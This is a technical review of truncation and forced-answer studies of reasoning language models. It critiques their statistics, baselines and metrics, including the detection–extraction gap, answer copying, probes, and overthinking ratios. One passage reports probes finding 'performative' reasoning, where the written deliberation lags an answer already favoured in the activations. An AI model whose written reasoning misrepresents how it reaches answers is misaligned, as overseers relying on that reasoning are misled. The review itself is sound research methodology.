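Two annotators working with Mo and colleagues independently labelled 134 cases in which successive forced answers agreed on a wrong answer, to see what kinds of wrong answer a forced stop produces. All the cases came from one run of the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, with traces of at most 3,072 tokens.

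In 56.7% of the cases, the model had not converged on any answer and responded to the stop message with an intermediate quantity, a placeholder or a guess. Another 18.7% were artefacts of the answer format. Only the remaining 24.6% were wrong answers that the model had settled on.

In one of Mo and colleagues' examples, the model has to find the cosine of an angle, and the correct answer is −24/25. The model answered 0 at each of the first 27 cuts, up to token 1,728 of a 3,683-token trace. It then mostly gave option letters, although the question had no options, before it reached −24/25 and kept it. A vote over all 57 forced answers from this trace would return 0, with 27 votes against 8 for the correct answer. In another example, the model has to express 3 inches as a fraction of 2 feet. It answered "D" at every cut from token 384 to token 1,600 and gave 1/8 only at the last cut.

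A scoring script can reject the letter D on a question without options, but it can't detect that the 0 is a placeholder. Sampling several answers from the same prefix may not expose the placeholder either, because if the model gives it most of the time, it becomes the majority answer. Mo and colleagues forced one answer per wording at each cut, so their results don't show how often more samples would have revealed the uncertainty.

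The proportions shouldn't be applied to forced answers in general. The sample contains only wrong answers that had repeated over a short stretch of the trace, and Mo and colleagues acknowledge that unconverged answers are most common there. Also, the annotators presumably judged convergence from the written trace, so they would have missed any answer the model held internally but had not written.

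A forced answer can also be a correct guess. Wang and Zhu found that 9–16% of forced answers were correct on problems where all four of a model's complete runs failed. The model may have been able to solve some of these problems on a fifth attempt, but the figure suggests that guessing can matter even in mathematics, where blind guesses are usually assumed to be almost never right.

An answer can also stay the same while the model becomes more certain of it. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, reasoning concentrated probability on the leading candidate for about two-thirds of the questions. A researcher who recorded only the most common forced answer would miss this change, which would appear as a rise in the share of samples giving that answer. The share of early answers that matched the model's usual free answer also fell from 67% to 56% on newer questions, those from the first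 quarter of 2026.

### Answers that a forced stop misses

Wang and Zhu looked for the opposite error by comparing forced answers with free continuations from the same prefixes. At each cut, they forced one answer with greedy decoding and a 64-token limit, and let the model continue freely eight times. They counted a problem as recoverable if at least six of the eight continuations were correct.

For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, 70% of the MATH-500 problems were recoverable after the first tenth of the trace, but only 34% had a correct forced answer. Wang and Zhu conclude in their title that "models know the answer before they can say it", and call this difference the detection–extraction gap.

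Two of their examples show how a forced answer can go wrong. For the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, the model answered 50 instead of −50. In another problem, it had to apply the function f(x) = 2^x four times, starting from 1, and take the square root of the result. The answer is 256, but the model gave 4, the value after two applications. In both cases, all eight free continuations were correct. They attribute 59% of the failures to a premature short output, 30% to an intermediate value and 11% to an error in a sign or similar detail. These categories overlap, since both 50 and 4 are also short outputs.

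Wang and Zhu write in their abstract that forced answers fail on 42% of the cases where free continuations recover the answer. That figure is too low, because the 208 failures they count are 42% of all 500 problems. If 70% of the problems were recoverable, forced answers failed on about 59% of those 350.

The explanation is less secure than the gap itself. Wang and Zhu argue that the stop message pushes the model into an unfamiliar situation, which distorts its answer. They support this with an inequality,

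gap ≤ d_TV(P_free, P_forced),

where the gap is the difference in accuracy between free and forced answers. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. "The answer is correct" is one such event, so the inequality must hold. But it holds for any two ways of getting an answer, and gives no reason why they differ.

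The forced answers and free continuations differ greatly in length as well as in the stop message. A forced answer has at most 64 tokens. In a sample of 100 problems, the free continuations averaged 2,276 tokens, slightly more than the 2,163 left in the original traces. With that much room, a model can solve the problem after the cut, whether or not it had the answer before. Comparing the five stop messages doesn't separate the effect of the message from that of the token limit, because all five asked for an immediate answer. A better test would keep the stop message and vary only the answer limit, or let the model continue freely for just 64 tokens.

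### Whether the answer comes from the prefix

A free continuation shows something about the prefix only if it does better than a fresh attempt at the question. Wang and Zhu report this baseline in an appendix. They compared the continuations with eight complete solutions from scratch, using only problems that the model could solve:

| Model and questions | From scratch | After 10% of the trace | After 50% of the trace |
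|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking, MATH-500 | 87.6% | 89.0% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 71.5% | 73.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 64.2% | 64.4% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 59.2% | 59.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 78.3% | 81.7% | 87.1% |

The first tenth of the trace adds 0.2 to 3.4 points, so the success of the early continuations comes almost entirely from the model's ability to solve the question rather than from anything it had worked out by the cut. The first half adds more, 4.7 to 8.8 points.

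The figures are not fully comparable, because the from-scratch ones come from a majority vote and the others are average shares of correct continuations. A vote usually scores higher than the average of its samples, so the comparison could understate the prefix's contribution.

Another problem, which works in the opposite direction, is that the scores for voting from scratch seem too low. Over all 500 MATH-500 problems, Qwen3-32B in thinking mode scored 71.8% by voting over eight complete solutions from scratch, but 82% on a single complete run. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 53.0% by voting and 81% on a single run. Voting over eight comparable runs shouldn't lower the score by 28 points, so something, perhaps a tighter token limit, probably lowered the scores of the runs used in the vote. Wang and Zhu use these low scores to argue that the prefix is essential on GPQA-Diamond, but a single run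 from scratch did almost as well as their method, which scored 83.3%.

Two further results suggest that the model hardly needed the early prefix. On 50 problems, continuations were right about 90% of the time after 2% of the trace, or roughly 60 tokens, when a model has often done little more than restate the question. Forced answers at that point were right 32% of the time. Wang and Zhu also replaced 30% of the tokens in each prefix with random ones. A tenth of the way through the trace, this lowered the accuracy of continuations only from 97.5% to 94.8%. They read this as evidence that the answer is deeply embedded in the model's state, but the result fits at least as well with the model ignoring the damaged text and solving the question again. Halfway through the trace, the same damage lowered accuracy by 9.3 points, so the prefix evidently mattered more by then.

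The corresponding baseline for forced answers is the empty prefix. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses it as the first cut of every trace.

### Token limits and small samples

Wang and Zhu also found that stopping early and voting over the continuations could score higher than using the complete trace. They attribute this to later thinking replacing correct answers with wrong ones. A token limit might also have lowered the complete traces' scores, which is worth checking before accepting their explanation.

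There are signs that a length limit cut off some of the thinking traces that were meant to be complete. Qwen3-32B scored 82% on MATH-500 with thinking and 91% without it, and Qwen3-8B scored 76% and 90%. Thinking normally helps on such problems. In results for Qwen3-14B that Wang and Zhu reproduce from the study that introduced DEER, skipping the thinking lowered accuracy on the same set by 5.6 points. Thinking traces are also about four times as long in Wang and Zhu's data, so they would reach a limit first. Wang and Zhu don't state the limit for complete traces, so this is hard to settle.

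Overwriting may still be part of the explanation. Wang and Zhu checked 29 problems that Qwen3-8B got wrong with a complete trace and right with an early stop, and found that the trace had reached the correct answer first and then replaced it. But those 29 are only 5.8% of the set, much less than the 14-point difference between thinking and not thinking.

The length limit on free continuations could also explain a fall in accuracy late in the trace. With Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, the share of correct continuations dropped from 81.0% at the halfway point to 67.5% after nine-tenths of the trace. Each continuation could be at most twice as long as the rest of the original trace. For an average trace of 2,878 tokens, that leaves about 576 tokens after the last cut, so a continuation that began to recheck its work could easily be cut off before it finished. Traces on GPQA-Diamond were longer,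 which left more room, and accuracy there rose throughout.

Eight continuations also measure a single prefix less precisely than Wang and Zhu claim. They state that the measured share of correct continuations is within 0.25 of the true probability at least 91% of the time, citing Hoeffding's inequality. For N independent samples, it bounds the chance of an error of ε or more by

2e^(−2Nε²).

With N = 8 and ε = 0.25, the bound is 2/e, or about 0.74, so the inequality guarantees only a 26% chance that the measured share is within 0.25 of the true value. A guarantee of 91% would take 25 samples. The actual chance is higher than the guarantee. If a continuation is right half the time, the measured share from eight samples is less than 0.25 away from the true value in 71% of cases.

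The threshold of six correct continuations is noisy for the same reason. If the model succeeds only half the time from a given cut, that cut still has a 14% chance of passing. The chance of at least one such pass is higher if the researcher checks nine cuts and keeps the first success.

### Copying an answer from the prefix

Reasoning models often write a conclusion such as "so the answer is 24" and then check it. An answer forced after that sentence may only repeat it. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, measured how strongly models rely on such statements by giving each model a GSM8K word problem with a complete written solution. In one condition, the reasoning was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer.

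| Model | Accuracy, correct last line | Accuracy, wrong last line | Gave the wrong stated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 28% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 99% | 2% | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 27% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 85% | 39% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 94% | 1% |

The larger models clearly copied less, although the tests varied somewhat in wording and sample size. This matters because many truncation studies use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and models of that size copied most of the time in these tests.

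A correct last line could also make up for bad reasoning. In a separate experiment, Qwen2.5-3B answered 95% of the questions correctly when the reasoning contained errors but the last line was right, and 40% when the reasoning was correct but the last line was wrong. So when a trace has already stated its conclusion, a correct forced answer is weak evidence that the preceding steps support that answer.

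When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the solution to a header above the question, Qwen2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time instead of 59%. So in a truncated trace, the text just before the cut is probably the most likely to end up in the answer. That would fit Wang and Zhu's finding that some of their wrong forced answers were intermediate values.

Most of these solutions came from the dataset, not from the model being tested, and a model might treat its own reasoning differently. Garcia checked this with solutions that Qwen2.5-3B had written. The model followed a wrong last line 69% of the time, about as often as with the dataset's solutions. The test used finished solutions to short problems, so the rate could be different for long, interrupted thinking.

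Removing the stated answer is the natural control. When Garcia introduced errors into the last third of each solution, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell by 76 points. When Garcia removed the answer line first, the same kind of damage lowered accuracy by only 4 points. The last steps mainly contained the answer, but the first result alone could have suggested that most of the reasoning happened there.

Copying doesn't explain every gain from a partial trace. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that most of the gain in accuracy remained after every sentence declaring an answer was removed from the reasoning given to a model. When cues in the reasoning were swapped to point to a wrong answer, the model followed them only about 6–8% of the time. The useful information seemed to be spread through the reasoning rather than concentrated in its last sentence.

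Garcia's results also show that models can use reasoning without a stated conclusion. In a stress test on 200 problems, accuracy was 58% with the answer line removed, compared with 6% when the model saw only the question. When Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B after each step of its own solution, its accuracy rose from 2% after one step to 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% with the complete solution. Fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually solved had a correct answer after the first step, so the model seems to have needed most of the steps it wrote for these problems.

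Deleting text from a prefix can itself cause errors. When Garcia first replaced the answer line with a sentence about verifying the computation, Qwen2.5-7B put a minus sign in front of 94 of its 100 answers. A more neutral sentence removed most of this effect, but accuracy was still far below its original level.

For truncated traces, a safer first step is to sort the unedited prefixes by whether the answer has already appeared. If forced accuracy is high only among prefixes that contain the answer, the curve mainly shows when the model wrote it down. This sorting needs some care because a small number such as 4 appears in most mathematical traces for unrelated reasons. A prefix without the answer can also be one trivial step away from it, as in "168 minus 9". Deleting the stated answers is then a useful second check on the remaining cases.

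### Comparing forced answers with the model's activations

A more independent check uses a probe instead of asking the model for an answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from the model's activations, which are the long lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer.

Boppana and colleagues used probes to predict which option a model would finally choose. Their main models were DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained the probes on MMLU-Redux questions, cutting the traces at random points so that the probes would learn to work with prefixes of any length. They then tested the probes on 528 other MMLU-Redux questions and 157 GPQA-Diamond questions.

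They compared the probe with two other methods at the same cuts. One was a forced answer limited to a single token. In the other, they gave the prefix to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a separate language model, and asked which answer the trace was heading towards. They told Gemini not to solve the question itself and allowed it to reply that the text gave no clear indication. All three methods had to predict the original model's final choice, whether or not it was correct.

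The probe showed the same pattern as the forced answers: it predicted well from the start on MMLU-Redux and improved gradually on GPQA-Diamond. The reader improved along with them on GPQA-Diamond but caught up only later on MMLU-Redux, where the model's choice was available before it could be inferred from the text.

Boppana and colleagues put a number on this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the trace. A value near zero in the table means that accuracy rose at about the same rate as the reader's:

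| Model and questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On GPQA-Diamond, the probe and the forced answer agree very closely for DeepSeek-R1 but only partly for GPT-OSS-120B. Their values are similar in every row, which is good evidence that one-token forced answers reflect something in the model's state and aren't only a product of the stop message. That evidence covers multiple-choice questions and two large models.

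Forced answers did worse when Boppana and colleagues repeated the comparison on MMLU-Redux with smaller, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. For the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the probe predicted the final choice better than the forced answer throughout the trace. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the two were about equally good in the first half, but then the forced answers became less accurate while the probe improved. The abrupt stop may disrupt these models, or the forced answer may depend too much on the reasoning just before the cut. Either way, a drop in the accuracy of forced answers doesn't always mean that the model is moving away from its final choice.

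Probes have weaknesses too. The successful ones combine activations from the whole prefix. The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the MMLU-Redux traces. A simpler probe that reads one token at a time was right only 31.9% of the time, barely above chance. The stronger probe might be partly combining clues into an answer itself instead of finding an answer that is already there.

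Boppana and colleagues tried to rule this out by training the same kind of probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2%. But random labels contain no pattern to learn, so any probe trained on them should score about that low on new questions. The control therefore doesn't show how much computation the real probe performs.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. Activations can contain information that predicts the final answer but plays no part in producing it. To show that the model uses this information, researchers would need to change the relevant activations and check whether the answer changes too.

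Probes need an empty-prefix baseline as much as forced answers do. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, some probes predicted the final choice well above chance while the model was still processing the question. On one history question, the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before any reasoning, and the trace then went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the text reads like deliberation when the activations already favour one answer. They say explicitly that they are not accusing models of deception.

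### Four meanings of "already knows"

Researchers who write that a model already knows the answer at some point in its trace may mean any of four things, and each needs a different test.

| Claim about the model at the cut | Test | Comparison the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| It can state the answer now | A forced answer of a few tokens | A second wording, the empty prefix, and prefixes that don't yet contain the answer |
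| It can derive the answer briefly | A forced answer with room for an ordinary solution | The empty prefix with the same limit, and the length of the answers |
| It would reach the answer if left to think | Free continuations | Complete runs from scratch with an adequate token limit |
| It encodes the answer internally | A probe on the activations | The same probe on the question alone, and a reader that sees only the text |

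None of these guarantees the others. A model can state an answer that it would later abandon. Abandoning it would be a mistake if the early answer was right, and a correction if it was the placeholder 0. A model can also be guaranteed to reach an answer that it hasn't begun to work out, as with an easy sum that it always gets right. Results from the distilled models suggest that an answer can be readable from the activations even when a forced stop fails to produce it.

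Qu and colleagues allowed long answers, so their vote tests whether the model can derive the answer with some further work. Their conclusion that long traces contained unused information is reasonable in that sense. But the vote doesn't show that the model could have stated the answer at the cut, or that the answer was already in its activations.

Wang and Zhu's results at the first tenth of the trace support a narrower conclusion than the one in their title. When cut off there, Qwen3-32B could state the answer to about a third of the MATH-500 problems, and it would have solved most of the others if left to think. But it would have solved nearly as many from scratch, so solving them after the cut doesn't show that it already had the answer. To test whether it did, a researcher could train a probe on the same prefixes and see whether it is more accurate than one given only the question. This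 is harder than in the multiple-choice studies, because a probe for free-form mathematics can't choose among four letters.

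## Comparing cut points, and how early answers become fixed

An accuracy curve can mislead even when a researcher measures every point well, because the points may come from different sets of questions or the researcher may have chosen which points to compare after seeing the results. Both problems affect claims about how early a model reaches its answer, since those claims compare cut points.

### Traces that end before the cut

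Suppose a model works on 100 questions. It finishes 60 easy ones within 1,500 tokens and is still thinking about 40 hard ones after 4,000.

| Cut (tokens) | Easy questions | Hard questions | Unfinished traces only | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 20% | 62% | 62% |
| 2,000 | 95% (finished) | 30% | 30% | 69% |
| 4,000 | 95% (finished) | 45% | 45% | 75% |

Accuracy rises on both easy and hard questions, but average accuracy over unfinished traces falls from 62% to 30% as the easy questions drop out. The last column also includes finished traces, using their final answers, which is the right way to estimate how well the model does by a deadline.

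Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, scored five open-weight models both ways on GPQA-Diamond and on 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam questions. With finished answers carried forward, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 50.4% without thinking to 60.0% at 512 tokens, 70.8% at 2,048 and 76.6% at 8,192. Its accuracy with complete traces was 76.8%. Among unfinished traces, accuracy stayed flat or fluctuated. By 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's traces on GPQA-Diamond and 9.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's were still running, so accuracy among unfinished traces at that point is based on a small group of questions that are probably harder than the rest.

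A later cut also gives the model a longer input, and length alone might affect its answer. To check this, Carlon and colleagues replaced each prefix with equally long reasoning about another question. Averaged over the cuts, accuracy fell by 17.8 points for Qwen3-14B and 18.1 for GPT-OSS-20B, so the rise in the curve depends on what the trace contains. Random tokens lowered accuracy less, which suggests that the borrowed reasoning misled the models.

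### Fractions of a finished trace

Cutting at fractions of the trace keeps every trace at every cut point, but it aligns the traces by their endings. A model normally stops thinking when it has an answer it accepts, so the 90% mark is always shortly before that moment, while a trace at token 4,000 could be at any stage. A curve plotted against fractions will therefore tend to rise towards the end. This rise shows that models are usually close to an answer when they are about to stop, but not how another 800 tokens would affect a trace that is still running.

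Fractions also depend on how much the model writes after it has its answer. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B mainly on its own shortest correct solutions to make it less wordy. In the median trace, the forced answer stopped changing 36% of the way through for the original model and 56% of the way through for the fine-tuned model. Measured in tokens, the fine-tuned model's answer stopped changing slightly sooner, after an average of 4,538 instead of 5,137. The fraction went up because the fine-tuned model wrote about half as much afterwards.

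Zhai and colleagues report a similar case on GSM8K. The 7-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 needed an average of 1.5 steps before a forced answer was correct, and QwQ-32B needed 1.2. By their measure, 67.5% of the DeepSeek model's steps were redundant, compared with 92.5% of QwQ-32B's. The percentages differ mostly because the DeepSeek model's traces averaged 5.5 steps and QwQ-32B's averaged 23, so it's best to report a cut point's position both in tokens and as a fraction of the trace.

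### Grouping by length or by outcome

Grouping traces by length also partly groups them by difficulty, as in Qu and colleagues' episode groups. Zhai and colleagues divided 450 DeepSeek-R1 solutions to MATH-500 problems into tenths by length. Accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth tenths and 44.4% in the longest. Because the longer solutions may be to harder problems, this gap could appear even if every extra step helped. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking showed no such drop in its longest tenth, which was 84.4% correct, better than any of the six tenths before it.

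Comparing traces of the same problem controls for difficulty. Lorup found 387 pairs of traces in which Qwen3.5-9B solved a problem in one trace and failed in the other, and the shorter trace was correct in 60% of the pairs. This doesn't show that length causes failures, because a model that starts badly may write more while trying to recover. When Lorup let 213 traces on hard problems that had reached a limit of about 32,000 tokens continue to 80,000, the model solved 32 more problems. So longer traces can be less accurate on average even if more thinking improves a given trace.

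Selecting traces by outcome can create a false trend in accuracy. Suppose forced answers are right half the time at every cut, and the model's own final answers are also right half the time. A researcher who keeps only the traces that ended correctly will see 50% accuracy at every cut and 100% at the end. Sampling new answers from the complete trace, as Guan and colleagues did, avoids this jump.

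Wang, McInerney and colleagues tested a rule for ending the thinking early on questions from GPQA-Diamond. When they kept only the questions on which at least 80% of the forced answers were correct by the end, the rule saved tokens. On the full set it had no advantage over a fixed token limit, because the model never solved many of the questions, and on others its accuracy started fairly high and then declined. A user can't leave such questions out, because nobody knows in advance which they are.

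### Better thinking or an earlier finish

Comparing two ways of thinking at the same cut raises the same issue, because one may finish sooner. Carlon and colleagues compared the low and medium effort settings of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with the high setting, using two model sizes and two question sets. Whenever a lower-effort trace finished, they cut the high-effort trace for the same question at the same length and took an answer from each. Across the eight comparisons, the lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

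It would be easy to conclude that the models think more efficiently at lower effort. But the lower-effort trace sets the length, so this comparison always catches it complete and usually catches the high-effort trace in the middle of its work. Carlon and colleagues therefore also compared the settings at a fixed cut of 512 tokens, where lower effort led by 2.8 to 19.0 points. They sorted the pairs of traces by which had finished and calculated what each group added to the lead:

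contribution = share of all pairs × difference in accuracy within the group.

For example, if only lower effort has finished in 40% of the pairs, and it is 30 points more accurate in those pairs, the group contributes 12 points.

| State of the two traces at 512 tokens | Contribution to lower effort's lead |
|---|---|
| Only lower effort has finished | +3.4 to +15.8 points |
| Neither has finished | −1.0 to +3.2 points |
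| Both have finished | −1.5 to +0.1 points |

Most of the lead came from cases where lower effort had finished and high effort was still thinking. Where neither had finished, the difference was small, and its 95% interval included zero in all eight comparisons. The lead still matters to someone who needs an answer within 512 tokens, but it doesn't show that lower effort's unfinished reasoning was better. High effort could be more accurate when it had time to finish.

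An instruction can also improve unfinished reasoning. Carlon and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to be concise and to reach a usable answer early, then ran it eight times on each of the 500 MMLU-Pro questions. At 512 tokens, the instruction raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%, and the share of runs that had finished with a correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. In the 2,476 pairs where neither run had finished, the instruction still added 2.7 points to accuracy, with an interval from 0.6 to 5.0. By 2,048 tokens, only 644 such pairs were left, and the interval, from −4.8 to 5.5, was too wide to determine whether the instruction helped.

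These unfinished pairs are also a selected group, because they exclude every question that either version answers quickly. Researchers should therefore report both the overall difference by the deadline and the difference among unfinished pairs.

### Step-wise Truncation Probing

Guan and colleagues proposed Step-wise Truncation Probing, which summarises a whole accuracy curve in two numbers. They sampled 16 traces for each of 963 questions from each of six open-weight models, cut the traces roughly every 256 tokens, and forced 16 answers at every cut. They report 70.5 billion tokens in all, over a hundred times as many as the traces contain, so nearly all must be in the forced answers.

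For a trace with n steps, let P(k) be the share of the 16 answers that are correct after k steps, and L(k) the number of thinking tokens up to that point. The reference point is the earliest cut with the highest measured accuracy:

k* = min{ k : P(k) = max_j P(j) }.

The overthinking ratio is the share of thinking tokens that come after it, and the accuracy degradation is the accuracy lost between it and the end of the trace:

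OR = 1 − L(k*) / L(n),

AD = P(k*) − P(n).

For example, if a 5,000-token trace first reaches its best score of 14 out of 16 after 2,000 tokens and ends at 12 out of 16, its OR is 60% and its AD is 12.5 points.

Guan and colleagues averaged over each question's traces, then over each benchmark's questions, and gave the benchmarks and models equal weight. The 90 AIME questions together count as much as the 500 from MATH-500.

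| Benchmark | Questions | Average thinking tokens | OR | AD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024–2026 | 90 | 13,121 | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 3,678 | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 5,668 | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench | 175 | 10,659 | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | – | 8,281 | 64.3% | 9.03 |

On average, 64.3% of the thinking came after the measured point with the highest accuracy, and accuracy was 9.03 points lower by the end. The average OR ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

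OR and AD measure different things. On MATH-500, the models reached their best accuracy early and mostly kept it, so OR was high and they lost little accuracy. GPQA-Diamond had a lower OR and by far the largest loss. Between two traces of the same question, OR differed by 20.2 points on average and AD by 10.1.

### How picking the best cut creates a loss

The reference point is the cut with the highest measured accuracy, so it tends to be one where the 16 answers were correct more often by chance. The last cut isn't selected for its accuracy, so it doesn't have this upward bias. AD compares the two, so it is biased towards finding a loss.

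The bias can be large. If a forced answer is right half the time at each of 30 cuts, further thinking doesn't change accuracy. But if the researcher samples answers independently at every cut, the best of the 30 measured scores will average about 0.75 and the last will average 0.50, an apparent loss of about 25 points. If the true accuracy is 0.9 at every cut, the best score is nearly always 1.0, and the apparent loss averages about 10 points. There is no bias when the model is always right or always wrong.

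Thirty cuts is realistic because an average trace of 8,281 tokens has slightly more than that. The bias may help explain the pattern in the table. On MATH-500 the models end up right about 95% of the time, so chance can have little effect. On GPQA-Diamond they are right 63% of the time and choose among four options, so many prefixes probably give mixed answers, and the bias is greatest for those prefixes.

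OR is also affected. In the example with a constant accuracy of 0.5, several cuts often tie for the best score, and the method takes the earliest. If the cuts are evenly spaced from the empty prefix to the complete trace, the chosen cut is on average about 41% of the way through, which gives an OR of 59%. Problems that the model never solves raise the average, since they always score 100%. So a figure like 64.3% is weak evidence of wasted thinking on its own. It is stronger evidence on MATH-500, where accuracy after the chosen cut is usually high.

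Guan and colleagues tested how the results depend on the number of answers by randomly dropping some of the 16 at each cut and recalculating everything:

| Answers per cut | OR | AD (points) | Same best cut as with all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 11.07 | 51.8% |
| 8 | 69.1% | 9.87 | 69.9% |
| 12 | 66.2% | 9.34 | 84.9% |
| 16 | 64.3% | 9.03 | 100% |

Both numbers fall as the number of answers increases, as one would expect if bias accounts for part of them. They are still falling at 16 answers, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that 16 may not be enough to find the true best cut.

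AD closely tracks the decline in sampling error. The formula 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut, reproduces all four values to within about 0.05 points. With unlimited answers, the formula gives a loss of about 7 points, though this is a rough estimate. If some cuts are clearly better than others, the bias should shrink faster as n grows, which would put the true loss between 7 and 9 points. Either way, sampling error seems unlikely to explain the whole loss.

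The published confidence interval, from 8.36 to 9.72 points, doesn't account for error in the forced answers, because Guan and colleagues resampled the questions and traces but kept the measured curves fixed.

Even when measured perfectly, AD cannot be negative, because the end of the trace is one of the cuts that can be chosen. If true accuracy drifts up and down with no overall trend, most traces will still end below their highest accuracy. AD therefore measures how much accuracy someone could gain by choosing the best cut for each trace in hindsight.

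The gain is smaller if all 16 traces of a question must share one token limit. Guan and colleagues calculated that the best possible accuracy is then about 76%, compared with 72.3% for complete traces and about 81% when each trace has its own cut. Luck affects the shared-limit result much less, because each score combines 256 answers instead of 16. But some of the difference between 76% and 81% must be real, because traces of the same question settle at different times.

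### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

The usual remedy for this kind of bias is to choose the cut with one set of answers and score it with another. With 16 answers per cut, the steps are:

1. Split the answers at every cut at random into two sets of eight.
2. Find the earliest best cut using only set A.
3. Calculate the accuracy at that cut, and at the end of the trace, using only set B, and subtract.
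4. Swap the sets, repeat with other random splits and average the results.

In the example where accuracy is always 0.5, the winning cut would score about 0.84 on set A and 0.50 on set B. The measured loss would average zero, which is correct. Single traces can now give a negative loss, and leaving those values out of the average brings the bias back.

This version will usually understate the gap between the best cut and the end, because a cut chosen using only eight answers often isn't really the best. The original method overstates the gap, so the two together give a range. Guan and colleagues recorded whether each answer was correct, so the split would need no new sampling.

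Splitting the answers doesn't fix OR, because the chosen position still depends partly on chance. A simple check is to simulate traces of the same length with constant accuracy, calculate their OR in the same way, and see how far the real OR exceeds the simulated one.

### When an answer counts as settled

Other researchers ask when the model's answer settles instead of looking for the best cut. They define settling differently from one another, so their figures can't be compared directly.

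| Study | The answer has settled when | Answers per cut | Traces included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, McInerney and colleagues | The share of correct answers stops rising | 128 | One per question | Sometimes within the first 10–20% of the token budget |
| *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* | The forced answer changes for the last time | 1 | All | Changes in 32% of queries, with about 760 tokens after the last change |
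| Zhai and colleagues | A forced answer is correct for the first time | 1 | Only those that ended correctly | 61–93% of steps come later |
| Lorup | Every later forced answer equals the trace's final answer | 1 | All | 54–64% of tokens come later |

These points can be far apart, as in this invented trace. The correct answer is 12, and the model also gives 12 as its final answer after 10,000 tokens. At each cut, the researcher first forces one answer and then 16 more.

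| Cut (tokens) | Single forced answer | Correct out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 | 3 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 15 | 7 |
| 4,000 | 12 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 12 | 14 |
| 6,000 | 12 | 16 |
| 7,000 | 9 | 12 |
| 8,000 | 12 | 15 |
| 9,000 | 12 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 15 |

The first correct answer comes at 2,000 tokens, with 80% of the thinking remaining. Accuracy peaks at 6,000 tokens, with 40% remaining, and the answer last changes at 8,000, with 20% remaining. Depending on which point they use, researchers could call this trace 80% or 20% redundant without measuring anything incorrectly.

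The order partly follows from logic. If a trace ends correctly, its first correct answer can't come after its last change, because every answer from the last change onwards is correct. The point of highest accuracy can fall anywhere. Zhai and colleagues leave out traces that end on a wrong answer, though these still have a last change, which marks when the model settled on the mistake.

### The first correct answer can be luck

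A single correct answer may be luck, and each extra cut adds another chance of a lucky answer. If each forced answer has an independent 20% chance of being right, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the first ten is right, even though the model would still get the next one wrong 80% of the time. Adding cuts therefore tends to make the first correct answer appear earlier in the trace, even if the model is the same.

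Zhai and colleagues found that one step was enough for the median correct trace in six of their eight combinations of model and benchmark. In one DeepSeek-R1 trace, for a problem about where log x² is defined, the first of 86 steps gives the domain. The other 85 repeat the argument in various ways and check other possible meanings of the notation. In a problem on converting between number bases, all 45 steps were necessary.

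But their search starts after the first step and never tests the empty prefix, so a model that can answer an easy question without thinking would still appear to need one step. This matters especially for QwQ-32B, because Koh and colleagues found that it scored nearly as well without a thinking phase when its answers could be long. On MATH-500, the redundant share fell as problems got harder in all four models. For the distilled 7-billion-parameter model, it was 73.1% on the easiest problems and 46.1% on the hardest.

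Zhai and colleagues also gave the same prefixes to GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't write a reasoning trace. Measured by its answers, only 31–60% of the steps were redundant. The difference was largest for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking on MATH-500, where 90.9% of the steps were redundant measured by its own answers and 31.0% measured by GPT-4o-mini's. Zhai and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model is better at reading its own style of reasoning. It may also be better at mathematics than GPT-4o-mini and solve many of the problems without the prefix. A test with an empty prefix would have shown whether it does.

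### The last change depends on the task and the spacing of cuts

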